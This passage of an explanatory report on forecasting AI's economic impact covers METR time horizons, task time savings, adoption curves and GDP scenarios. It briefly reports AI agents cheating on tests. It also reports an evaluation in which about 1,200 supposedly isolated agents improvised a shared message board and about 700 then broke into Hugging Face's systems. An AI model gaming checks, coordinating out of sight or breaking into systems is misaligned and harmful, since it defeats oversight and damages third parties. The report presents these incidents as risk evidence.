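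The growth rate of agents' time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings were systematically too long or too short.

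Even if the doubling time is reliable, some doublings may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier range could overstate how fast agents will progress on longer tasks.

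### From passing a benchmark to doing a job

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can automate an eight-hour working day. The people it times are new to each task, whereas an employee knows the project and the colleagues. The tasks are also mostly software work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. In METR's research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

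SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can fix real software bugs, using automatic checks to decide whether each fix works. According to the news summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the software's maintainers rejected half of the fixes that had passed, because the code quality was poor or the fixes broke the project's conventions.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&amp;D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did less well on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The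 models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own research work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because the two kinds of task differ so much, but a forecaster who estimates the share of office work agents can do directly from the benchmark trend is likely to overestimate it badly.

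### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

The highest estimate in wide use of the gain per task comes from Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*. The two Anthropic researchers took 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service. For each one, they had Claude estimate how many hours a competent professional would need to do the work without AI, and how many minutes the user had spent, including typing, reading the answers and reviewing them.

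By these estimates, the average task would take a person 1.4 hours without AI, and AI saved about 80 percent of that time. The saving ranged from 20 percent for checking diagnostic images to about 95 percent for compiling information from reports. Users developed teaching materials in 11 minutes, for example, when Claude estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 4.5 hours.

To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. For each task, they took the logarithm of the time without AI divided by the time with it, and weighted it by the task's share of all US wages. They assumed no time savings on tasks that didn't appear in the sample. Summing the results, they estimated that if every firm adopted today's models over ten years, annual labor productivity growth would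 rise by 1.8 percentage points, and total factor productivity growth by 1.1 points. Software developers account for 19 percent of the total gain, far more than any other occupation.

This result implies that the tasks in the sample account for roughly 11 percent of wages, because a saving of 80 percent is 1.6 in logarithms and ten years of 1.8 points add up to about 0.18. That share is smaller than Acemoglu's 20 percent. The productivity estimate is still much higher than his because it assumes full adoption and a very large gain on each task.

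Tamkin and McCrory checked Claude's estimates in two ways. They first varied the wording of the request on 1,800 conversations, and the resulting estimates had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 with each other. They then had Claude estimate how long 1,000 software tickets, which are short descriptions of a bug or feature, had taken developers who recorded their actual times. The rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for the developers' own. This is a good result for Claude, which had only the title and description of each ticket, whereas the developers knew the code.

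A rank correlation measures only whether Claude puts tasks in the right order, but a saving depends on the actual number of hours. The developers did much better than Claude on the correlation of the logarithms, which takes the size of the differences into account (0.67 against 0.46). Claude overestimated the time that short tasks take and underestimated the time for long ones. Its estimates tended to be too high overall, which inflates the estimated saving.

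The tickets also test only the estimate of time without AI. Tamkin and McCrory had no data to check the time with AI, and they say they can't see the work people do after they close the chat. That work could be substantial. For a task of average length, 84 minutes, an 80 percent saving leaves 17 minutes of work. If the user then spends half an hour checking and correcting the result, the saving falls from 80 to 44 percent, or from 1.6 to 0.6 in natural logarithms.

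The two researchers describe their figure as an exercise, not a prediction. They also assume that AI does not improve over ten years, which lowers the estimate.

### What failure costs

The first version of the calculation assumed that every conversation succeeded. In January 2026 Appel and colleagues repeated it on a million conversations from Claude.ai and a million records from Anthropic's API, which firms use to build Claude into their own software. They had Claude judge from each transcript whether it had completed the task. Multiplying each task's time saving by its success rate lowered the estimate from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API.

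In the API data, Claude succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45 percent of those that would take five hours or more. The success rate fell to 50 percent at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai it fell much more slowly and would reach 50 percent at about 19 hours if the trend continued. Appel and colleagues think this may be because Claude.ai users break long tasks into steps and correct the model along the way. In both cases people choose which tasks to give Claude, so the rates probably overstate how well it would do on work in general.

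The cutoff for which tasks to count affects the result more than the correction for failure does. Appel and colleagues counted only tasks with at least 200 observations in the million conversations, a cutoff they chose because it reproduced the earlier figure of 1.8. Including every task with at least 15 observations would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year, before any correction for failure. Tasks that seldom appear in the conversations add a lot because Appel and colleagues assumed that if a few people save time on a task with AI, everyone who does that task will eventually save as much.

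The correction itself is probably too small. Multiplying the saving by the success rate treats a failure as a task on which AI saves nothing, but a failed attempt by an agent costs time. Suppose a task takes four hours by hand. An employee spends 15 minutes giving the agent its instructions and 30 minutes reviewing the result, and if the agent has failed, she does the whole task herself. The expected time is 45 minutes plus four hours times the probability of failure, so the saving is

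saving = success rate − (setup time + review time) / time by hand

With these numbers, the second term is 0.19. The table compares the result with what Appel and colleagues' method would give for the same task.

| Success rate | Expected time | Time saved | Gain in logarithms | Gain with the January 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 45 minutes | 81 percent | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 90 percent | 69 minutes | 71 percent | 1.25 | 1.51 |
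| 60 percent | 141 minutes | 41 percent | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 50 percent | 165 minutes | 31 percent | 0.37 | 0.84 |

At a success rate of 60 percent, the January method gives almost twice the gain. Appel and colleagues defend the method by assuming that a task consists of many smaller parts and that workers hand over only the parts AI does well. That assumption is reasonable when workers know in advance where the AI will fail, but the table describes workers who find out only when they review the result.

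The formula also shows why agents need long tasks to save much time. If setup and review still take 45 minutes, a one-hour task takes 15 percent longer with an agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time. A five-hour task takes 30 percent less time even if the agent succeeds only 45 percent of the time, though its output would probably take longer to review.

The employee could also let the agent try again. If each attempt has an independent 60 percent chance of success, one retry raises the saving on the four-hour task from 41 to 58 percent. But if an agent that fails once always fails again, the retry wastes another 45 minutes and the saving falls to 34 percent. METR's data suggest that failures often repeat. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks close to the model's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the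 rest.

Agents fail more often on long tasks partly because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a ten-step task 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power) and a twenty-step task 36 percent of the time. To complete ten steps 90 percent of the time, it needs to get each one right 99 percent of the time. Consistent with this, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. If the agent in the first example could catch and repair half of its errors, its success rate over ten steps would rise from 60 to 78 percent.

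A longer time horizon therefore also increases the time saved on tasks already within agents' reach. On METR's curve, with b equal to 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on a third of four-hour tasks, and one with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on three quarters. In the example, this raises the saving from 15 to 56 percent. A forecast in which a longer horizon raises only the affected share leaves out this increase.

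### Trials and field studies

Tamkin and McCrory note that controlled trials have found smaller time savings than they did. They list 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, as well as one trial in which AI made the work take longer. Most of these trials tested earlier systems, and not all of the numbers are time savings. The 14 percent is the rise in issues resolved per hour in the customer-service study, which corresponds to a time saving of 12 percent.

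In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20 percent. This is a reason to distrust estimates of time savings based on users' impressions. Estimates that a model makes from a transcript could have the same problem.

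In February, METR (2026) reported different results from a follow-up experiment, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to speed.

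METR thinks these numbers understate the gain because the trial lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. As agents get better, fewer people will agree to work without them, which will make randomized trials of this kind harder to run.

Selection has the opposite effect in the conversation data. People bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, so the average saving is higher than it would be across all their work. In a report on usage in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and got successful answers more often. They may have learned to use Claude better, or the people it didn't help may have stopped using it. The gain would grow as more workers gain experience only if users are learning.

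*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. This measures how fast the models improve, which depends on computing power as well as researchers' time. It doesn't mean that an Anthropic employee gets through twice as much work, so it can't be used as a gain per task.

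### Why software rewrites go so well

The most impressive results with agents come from large software projects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines that runs JavaScript code, into Rust in 11 days.

Rewriting a program suits agents unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results automatically, so an agent can find most of its own mistakes and try again without help. In the four-hour example, if tests replace the half hour of review and the agent keeps trying until they pass, the employee spends only the 15 minutes of setup and saves 94 percent of the time. The computing for each failed attempt usually costs much less than an employee's time.

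Tests can miss problems. Half of the fixes that passed SWE-bench did not satisfy the maintainers, and the two horizons for OpenAI's model differ because some of its attempts cheated. Still, few jobs outside programming have a comparable check, which is one reason Acemoglu expects smaller gains there.

AI developers also train their models most heavily on work that a computer can score. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. A forecaster shouldn't apply the gain from a software rewrite to the rest of office work. It is better to split the affected share into work with an automatic check and work without one, and to estimate the gain per task separately for each.

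### The gain that forecasters should start from

Korinek and colleagues, one of whom is McCrory, start their three scenarios in mid-2026 with log gains of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45, which are time savings of 26 to 36 percent. These gains are about a quarter of the 1.6 from the conversation study, which covers the time saved while the user is talking to Claude. Korinek and colleagues instead draw on field trials and the experience of leading firms, and want the gain for the whole job, including the time spent on instructions, checking and mistakes.

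The estimates are easier to compare on one scale.

| Estimate | What it covers | Time saved | Gain in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and McCrory | Claude's estimates from 100,000 conversations | 80 percent | 1.6 |
| Korinek and colleagues | Starting values for scenarios, mid-2026 | 26 to 36 percent | 0.30 to 0.45 |
| METR's follow-up, returning developers | Trial, late 2025 | 18 percent | 0.20 |
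| METR's follow-up, new developers | Trial, late 2025 | 4 percent | 0.04 |
| METR's first trial | Trial, early 2025 | −19 percent | −0.17 |

The starting values are higher than anything METR measured, which is defensible because METR's follow-up probably missed the most suitable tasks and models have improved since. The starting values also fit the four-hour example. Claude succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly that length in the API data, and at that success rate the example gives a time saving of 31 percent, or 0.37 in logarithms. The example's setup and review times are only illustrative, so it is a plausibility check on the starting values, not independent evidence for them.

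Replacing the 1.6 with a gain of 0.30 to 0.45 lowers Anthropic's projection from 1.8 points a year to between 0.3 and 0.5 points, even if every firm adopts AI within ten years. Applying the January correction as well would be wrong, because gains measured across the whole job already account for the failures.

The scenarios differ most in how the gain changes after 2026. It stays at 0.30 until 2030 in the most modest scenario, reaches 0.45 in the middle one and rises to 0.80 in the most extreme. If setup and review times in the example don't change, an agent would have to succeed on 45 percent of four-hour tasks to produce a gain of 0.30, 55 percent for 0.45 and 74 percent for 0.80. Cutting the review from 30 minutes to 10 would lower each required success rate by about 8 points, so better ways of checking an agent's work could raise productivity as much as better agents.

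## How fast firms put agents to use

The affected share, the gain per task and the labor share together determine how much productivity would rise if firms used AI for all the work it suits. How much of that rise arrives by a given date depends on how fast firms adopt AI. If the full gain is 8 percent, AI adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth when adoption takes ten years, and less than 0.3 when it takes thirty. Forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore publish growth figures that differ threefold.

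New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last firms come round. Forecasters describe this S shape with a logistic curve:

adoption share = ceiling / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the date, t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half its ceiling, and k is the slope, which sets how fast the curve climbs. Adoption rises fastest at t₀, at a rate of 12.5 percentage points a year if the slope is 0.5 and the ceiling is 100 percent.

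### Fitting the curve

A forecaster can draw the whole adoption curve from a starting value, a ceiling and one assumed later value. Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 AI does 10 percent of the work it could do, and they set the ceiling at 100 percent. For the start of 2030, they assume 20, 40 or 60 percent, depending on the scenario.

The slope is calculated from the odds, which are the share of work done with AI divided by the share not yet converted. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the odds grow by the same proportion every year. If adoption rises from 10 to 40 percent in 3.5 years, the odds rise sixfold, from 1/9 to 2/3, so the slope is the natural logarithm of 6 divided by 3.5, or 0.51. If adoption reaches 20 percent instead, the odds rise 2.25-fold and the slope is 0.23. If it reaches 60 percent, the odds rise 13.5-fold and the slope is 0.74.

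Only the starting value rests on data, and it hardly constrains the result. All three curves pass through 10 percent in mid-2026, and a year later they have reached only 12, 16 and 19 percent. If the true starting value were 5 or 20 percent, the slope would change to 0.73 or 0.28, but the middle scenario would still reach 40 percent in 2030 because the forecaster chose that number. Early data constrain the ceiling even less. A curve with a ceiling of 50 percent can pass through the same 10 and 40 percent, but by mid-2036 it has levelled off at 50 percent, while the curve with a ceiling of 100 percent has reached 95.

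The scenarios also differ in the affected share and the gain per task. The product of these two inputs and adoption is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Measured in logarithms, adoption accounts for 37 percent of that gap, slightly more than either of the other inputs.

### What the surveys count

The main American source is a Census Bureau survey that asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The Bureau at first asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share of firms saying yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI used in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent. At the pace of the previous two years, actual adoption would have taken more than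 a year to rise that much.

The U.S. Census Bureau changed its wording again in October 2026 and now asks about "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The effect looks small so far. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the survey results by the consultant Kent Applied, puts AI use in healthcare at 24.6 percent in the last survey before the change and at 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the two after it.

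The readings between the two changes can be compared with each other. Adoption rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. If every firm eventually adopts, that implies a slope of 0.50, almost exactly the middle scenario's. But the slope was 0.32 up to early May and 0.71 after it, a difference that covers most of the range between the modest and extreme scenarios. A forecaster who ignored the rewording and fitted one curve from September 2023 would get 0.70.

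Firms' plans help predict AI use in the near term. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, the Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the AI use that firms expected with their actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. The forecasts improved, but they look only six months ahead, which is short for a projection to 2030.

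### From firms to work

The task formula requires the share of suitable work done with AI, not the share of firms using it. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so weighting firms by employment raises the adoption rate. In Willison's chart of Census data to early October 2026, 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23 percent of those with one to four. Census Bureau researchers found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers.

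Even that figure is much higher than the share of work done with AI. The same researchers asked about 15 business functions and found that 57 percent of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer. A firm counts as a user even if only its marketing department drafts some copy with a chatbot. Suppose the functions where firms have introduced AI contain half their suitable work, and staff use it on 60 percent of occasions. The adoption share is then 0.32 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 10 percent. The 0.5 and 0.6 are invented for illustration. Korinek and colleagues also choose 10 percent, arguing that adopters use AI for few tasks and only some of the time, but they don't derive it from measurements either.

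Other surveys give far higher numbers, mostly because they count something else. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figure with a survey of individuals, in which about 41 percent used generative AI for work in November 2025. An Atlanta Fed survey of business leaders gave 78 percent. Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, says the Atlanta Fed figure is so high because it is weighted by headcount, so one executive's yes counts for every employee. Weighting can't fully explain the gap, because the Census figure is still only 32 percent when weighted by employment.

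Another measure is whether firms pay for AI. Ramp, a corporate spending company, found that 55.9 percent of the businesses in its data did so in September 2026, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) cautions that this measure leaves out free tools and AI built into other software, and does not show how much businesses use what they buy.

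*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, is the best evidence that firms' use of AI is light. In the survey, 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

None of these figures measures agents separately. The Census question covers every kind of AI, and hours of use would miss most of what an agent does, because it works while its user does something else. The nearest evidence is on automation. Korinek and colleagues cite Anthropic data in which people hand the whole task to Claude in about half of conversations on its chat service and about three quarters of use through the API. But in the Census data, 66 percent of firms using AI said they used it only to help workers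 with tasks. The scenarios start with agents doing 10 percent of the work suitable for them, and the actual share is probably much lower.

### Other forecasters' curves

Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, also uses an S-curve. Santaniello and Moroz (2026), in *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact*, expect firms in most advanced economies to use generative AI in 80 percent of possible applications by 2040. They project that it will make the US economy 3.5 percent more productive over the next decade and 4.5 percent more productive in the long run. The Anthropic estimate by Tamkin and McCrory assumed universal adoption within ten years. A logistic curve never reaches its ceiling, so the table treats universal adoption as 95 percent.

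All five curves in the table start at 10 percent in mid-2026 and have a ceiling of 100 percent. To isolate the effect of adoption, the last column uses the same eventual TFP gain of about 8 percent in every row. That gain is the labor share (0.6) multiplied by the middle scenario's 2030 values for the affected share (30 percent) and the gain per task (0.45 in logarithms).

| Assumption | Slope | Adoption, start of 2030 | Adoption, mid-2036 | Addition to TFP growth, mid-2026 to 2030 |
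|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.23 | 20 percent | 53 percent | 0.2 points a year |
| Santaniello and Moroz | 0.27 | 22 percent | 61 percent | 0.3 points a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 0.51 | 40 percent | 95 percent | 0.7 points a year |
| Tamkin and McCrory | 0.51 | 40 percent | 95 percent | 0.7 points a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 0.74 | 60 percent | 99 percent | 1.2 points a year |

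The same eventual gain adds five times as much to growth in the bottom row as in the top row. Universal adoption in ten years is the same curve as the middle scenario, although it sounds like the boldest assumption. Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent after ten years is lower than any in the table, and even the modest curve passes it before the end of 2030.

The boost to growth also fades once adoption passes 50 percent. In the middle scenario, it peaks at about 1.0 points a year in late 2030, then shrinks toward zero as adoption levels off. Santaniello and Moroz get the same pattern in their fast-adoption scenario, where the extra growth is largest in the early years. A forecaster who measures AI's contribution in the steep part of the adoption curve and extends it for decades will badly overestimate it.

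### Slow or fast

The main argument for expecting slow adoption is that firms have to reorganize before they benefit from agents, as factory owners did with electric motors. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can run several adjacent steps as a chain. Suppose a job has five steps and AI can do all but the third. The worker checks the AI's work after the second step, does the third herself and checks again at the end. If each of these takes 20 minutes, she spends an hour on the job. When a better model can also do the third step, she checks once and spends 20 minutes. A small improvement in the AI cuts her time by two thirds, but only if the firm redesigns the job around the chain. It may even be worth giving the AI a step that a person does better, to avoid breaking the chain.

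Problems with liability and access to data take longer to fix than a job description. A firm is responsible for what its agents do, and an agent can't reconcile accounts it isn't allowed to open. But agents can also damage any system the firm lets them use. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from each other, improvised a shared message board. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Given such risks, a cautious legal department could reasonably wait a few years before allowing agents to be used.

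Computing power is scarce too. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centers has raised memory chip prices and may keep raising them while it exceeds production capacity. A shortage would affect agents first because they use more computing power.

AI software gets cheaper unusually quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient every year. If costs fall nearly that fast, the share of exposed tasks worth doing with AI within ten years will be far higher than the 23 percent Acemoglu assumed. But greater efficiency doesn't guarantee lower prices while chips are scarce.

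Firms can also adopt AI on the computers they already have, without installing anything new, and a provider can replace the model overnight. Many workers start using AI before their employer adopts it. The Census Bureau researchers found firms that had not formally adopted AI but whose staff used it for their tasks.

I find the case for fast adoption convincing for chat assistants, which people can use without changing anyone else's job. Agents need permissions, checks and redesigned jobs, so they will probably spread more slowly than the survey figures suggest. Given the Census readings, a slope of about 0.5 is a sensible central assumption for AI as a whole to 2030, with a range of about 0.3 to 0.7. The share of firms using AI could overstate the pace of adoption, because late adopters are probably lighter users, or understate it, because existing users extend AI to more of their work.

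### Two thresholds

A logistic curve assumes that existing firms gradually take up AI. Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that the economic effect depends on two different abilities. Competence is how well an agent does individual tasks, and raises output per worker in a firm of any size. Coordination is how well agents work together, and determines whether output per worker holds up as the firm grows. Human firms stop growing at some point because people lose information in handovers and pursue their own interests. In the paper's numerical example, output per worker is highest at

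best firm size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination score of the firm's members. Human specialists score 0.75, which gives a best size of six. A score of 0.95 gives 34 and a score of 0.99 gives 174. At 1 the limit disappears, because each extra agent makes the others more productive.

This helps explain why capable models have changed the economy so little. In the example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Each has an overall competence of 1.8 alone, because the weaker skill limits the stronger one, but together they reach 5. Copies of one AI model share the same weaknesses, so a human team can outperform an AI that beats the average person. If AI surpasses every human in competence but not in coordination, each copy produces more, though the best AI firm still has only about seven copies. If AI passes the coordination threshold,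 a single giant firm takes over any market large enough to absorb its output.

Firms can replace human specialists with AI gradually or suddenly. When Imas and colleagues hold AI's coordination at 0.96 and raise its competence from 3 to 3.4, a mixed firm replaces its human specialists little by little. When they hold competence at 4 and raise coordination from 0.80, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, then lose them at once, because firms made up only of AI can undercut the human ones.

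If this argument is right, forecasters should track how well agents work together as well as how long a task each can finish. Agents still seem to coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and in which adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39 to 70 percent. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who in September 2026 attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

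The paper gives no dates, and Imas and colleagues say that their scenarios are not forecasts. The sudden drop depends on the assumption that people won't work for less than the full cost of running one AI copy. If they will work for as little as a quarter of that cost, the specialists keep their jobs even alongside superhuman AI, at reduced pay. Firms in the model reorganize instantly, so it describes the conditions under which AI firms could win. How soon they did would still depend on liability, data access and the supply of chips.

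Even so, a forecaster who relies on adoption surveys could miss such a change, because the Census Bureau surveys only businesses with employees and a firm made up entirely of agents has none.

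## From task savings to growth in the whole economy

The gain in TFP is the product of the affected share, adoption, the gain per task and the labor share. GDP can rise by much more than TFP if firms respond by investing, and by less if displaced workers can't find jobs. Korinek and colleagues model these steps in three scenarios (modest, substantial and extreme), which Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026. The model is simple enough to calculate the middle scenario by hand.

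### The inputs

| Input, start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Adoption share | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain per task, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks for people, per task automated | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

Korinek and colleagues use an automation share of 0.5 to describe today's chat assistants and 0.9 to describe a world where agents are the norm.

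The last row covers work that doesn't exist yet. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that new tasks for workers appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones between 1947 and 1987, but only about half as fast as machines took over old ones between 1987 and 2017. The modest scenario continues the recent pattern, and the extreme one assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people.

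Three more inputs are the same in every scenario. Workers receive 60 percent of national income. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so demand shifts only weakly toward tasks that get cheaper. A 1 percent rise in the yearly cost of using capital (its rental rate) eventually increases the capital stock by 3 percent.

### The middle scenario by hand

In the middle scenario, AI does 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 percent, of the economy's work in 2030. The TFP gain is

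0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent. The gain in output per worker has four parts:

0.0540 + 0.0675 − 0.0203 − 0.0150 = 0.0862

The cost saving is 0.0540, which is 12 percent of the work times a gain of 0.45. It is larger than the TFP gain because it is calculated on the assumption that capital grows in step with output.

The 0.0675 comes from work that moves from people to machines. AI automates three quarters of the 12 percent, or 9 percent of all work, but one new task appears for every four it takes over, so the net shift is 6.75 percent. The people who used to do that work produce something else.

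The deduction of 0.0203, which is half of 0.09 × 0.45, reflects weak substitution. Automated work gets cheaper, but buyers don't purchase enough more of it to keep their spending constant, so it needs less capital than the old wage bill would imply. The last deduction, 0.0150, arises because capital becomes scarce. Its rental rate rises by about 4.5 percent, so firms use less of it than they would at the old price.

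The total is 8.6 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm), or 9.0 percent, compared with the published GDP gain of 8.3 percent. The approximation accounts for little of the difference, since solving the same equations exactly gives 8.5 log points. The full model also includes people who have lost office jobs and not yet found others, and their lost output accounts for most of the difference.

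The growth-accounting identity gives the same answer. Capital per worker rises by 13.5 log points, and capital receives 40 percent of income, so capital deepening contributes 5.4 points. Adding the 3.2 points of TFP gives 8.6. In this scenario, more than 60 percent of the gain comes from capital deepening.

### Why agents raise GDP more than TFP

The TFP formula doesn't include the automation share. If AI cuts the cost of a contract review by a third, the gain in TFP is the same whether an agent does the review alone or a lawyer does it faster with AI's help. The effect on GDP differs, because an agent needs computing capital and frees the lawyer to do other work.

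The table shows the results of the approximate equations when only the automation share in the middle scenario changes. All numbers are log points above the path without AI.

| Share of AI use that is automation | TFP | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI only assists) | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.50 (chat) | 3.2 | 10.4 | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.75 (middle scenario) | 3.2 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
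| 0.90 (agents the norm) | 3.2 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 2.0 |

Moving from chat to agents adds 2 points to output and lowers the average wage by 1.1 points, with no change in TFP. A forecaster who converts a TFP estimate into GDP with a fixed multiplier will therefore understate the effect of agents, if firms make the investment. The comparison also holds the gain per task constant, although agents probably save more time per task than chat assistants when they succeed.

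### Where the capital comes from

The response of capital is the least certain of the model's common inputs. Korinek and colleagues rerun two scenarios with other values.

| Rise in capital stock per 1 percent rise in its rental rate | GDP, substantial | Average wage, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | +6.4 percent | −1.6 percent | +21.3 percent | −9.2 percent |
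| 3 percent (main case) | +8.3 percent | +2.1 percent | +32.4 percent | +9.7 percent |
| 6 percent | +9.1 percent | +3.7 percent | +37.2 percent | +18.3 percent |
| No limit | +10.0 percent | +5.6 percent | +43.3 percent | +30.1 percent |

Workers lose when capital is scarce because its owners collect the gains through higher returns. Workers and owners share any TFP gain, so a large enough rise in the return to capital must lower wages. In one variant, Korinek and colleagues keep the middle scenario's technology but assume 90 percent automation, no new tasks, slow job changes and scarce capital. GDP is 7.2 percent higher in 2030, yet total labor income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP.

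The main case requires a great deal of investment. Capital in the model is worth 3.5 years of GDP, and the middle scenario has 13.8 percent more of it by 2030, or nearly half a year's GDP. Building that in three and a half years takes roughly 14 percent of GDP a year in investment, on top of the 24 percent the model's economy needs to grow at its normal rate. The extreme scenario needs more than half of GDP a year in extra investment. Korinek and colleagues concede that their value is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They defend it by arguing that the capital is mostly computing equipment, which firms can finance on world markets and build in a year or two.

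Falling chip prices help because each dollar then buys more real capital, but a forecaster may still prefer to start from an investment figure. If AI leads firms to invest an extra 3 percent of GDP a year, the capital stock is 3 percent larger after three and a half years, which adds 1.2 percent to GDP. Together with the TFP gain, this raises GDP by about 4.4 percent, just over half the published figure, under the same assumptions about AI.

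### Three scenarios for 2030

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, above the path without AI | 0 | 1.6 percent | 8.3 percent | 32.4 percent |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| TFP, above the path without AI | 0 | 0.7 percent | 3.1 percent | 13.4 percent |
| Labor share of income | 60.0 percent | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
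| Wages in cognitive jobs, against the path without AI | 0 | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
| Wages in all other jobs, against the path without AI | 0 | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8 percent | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

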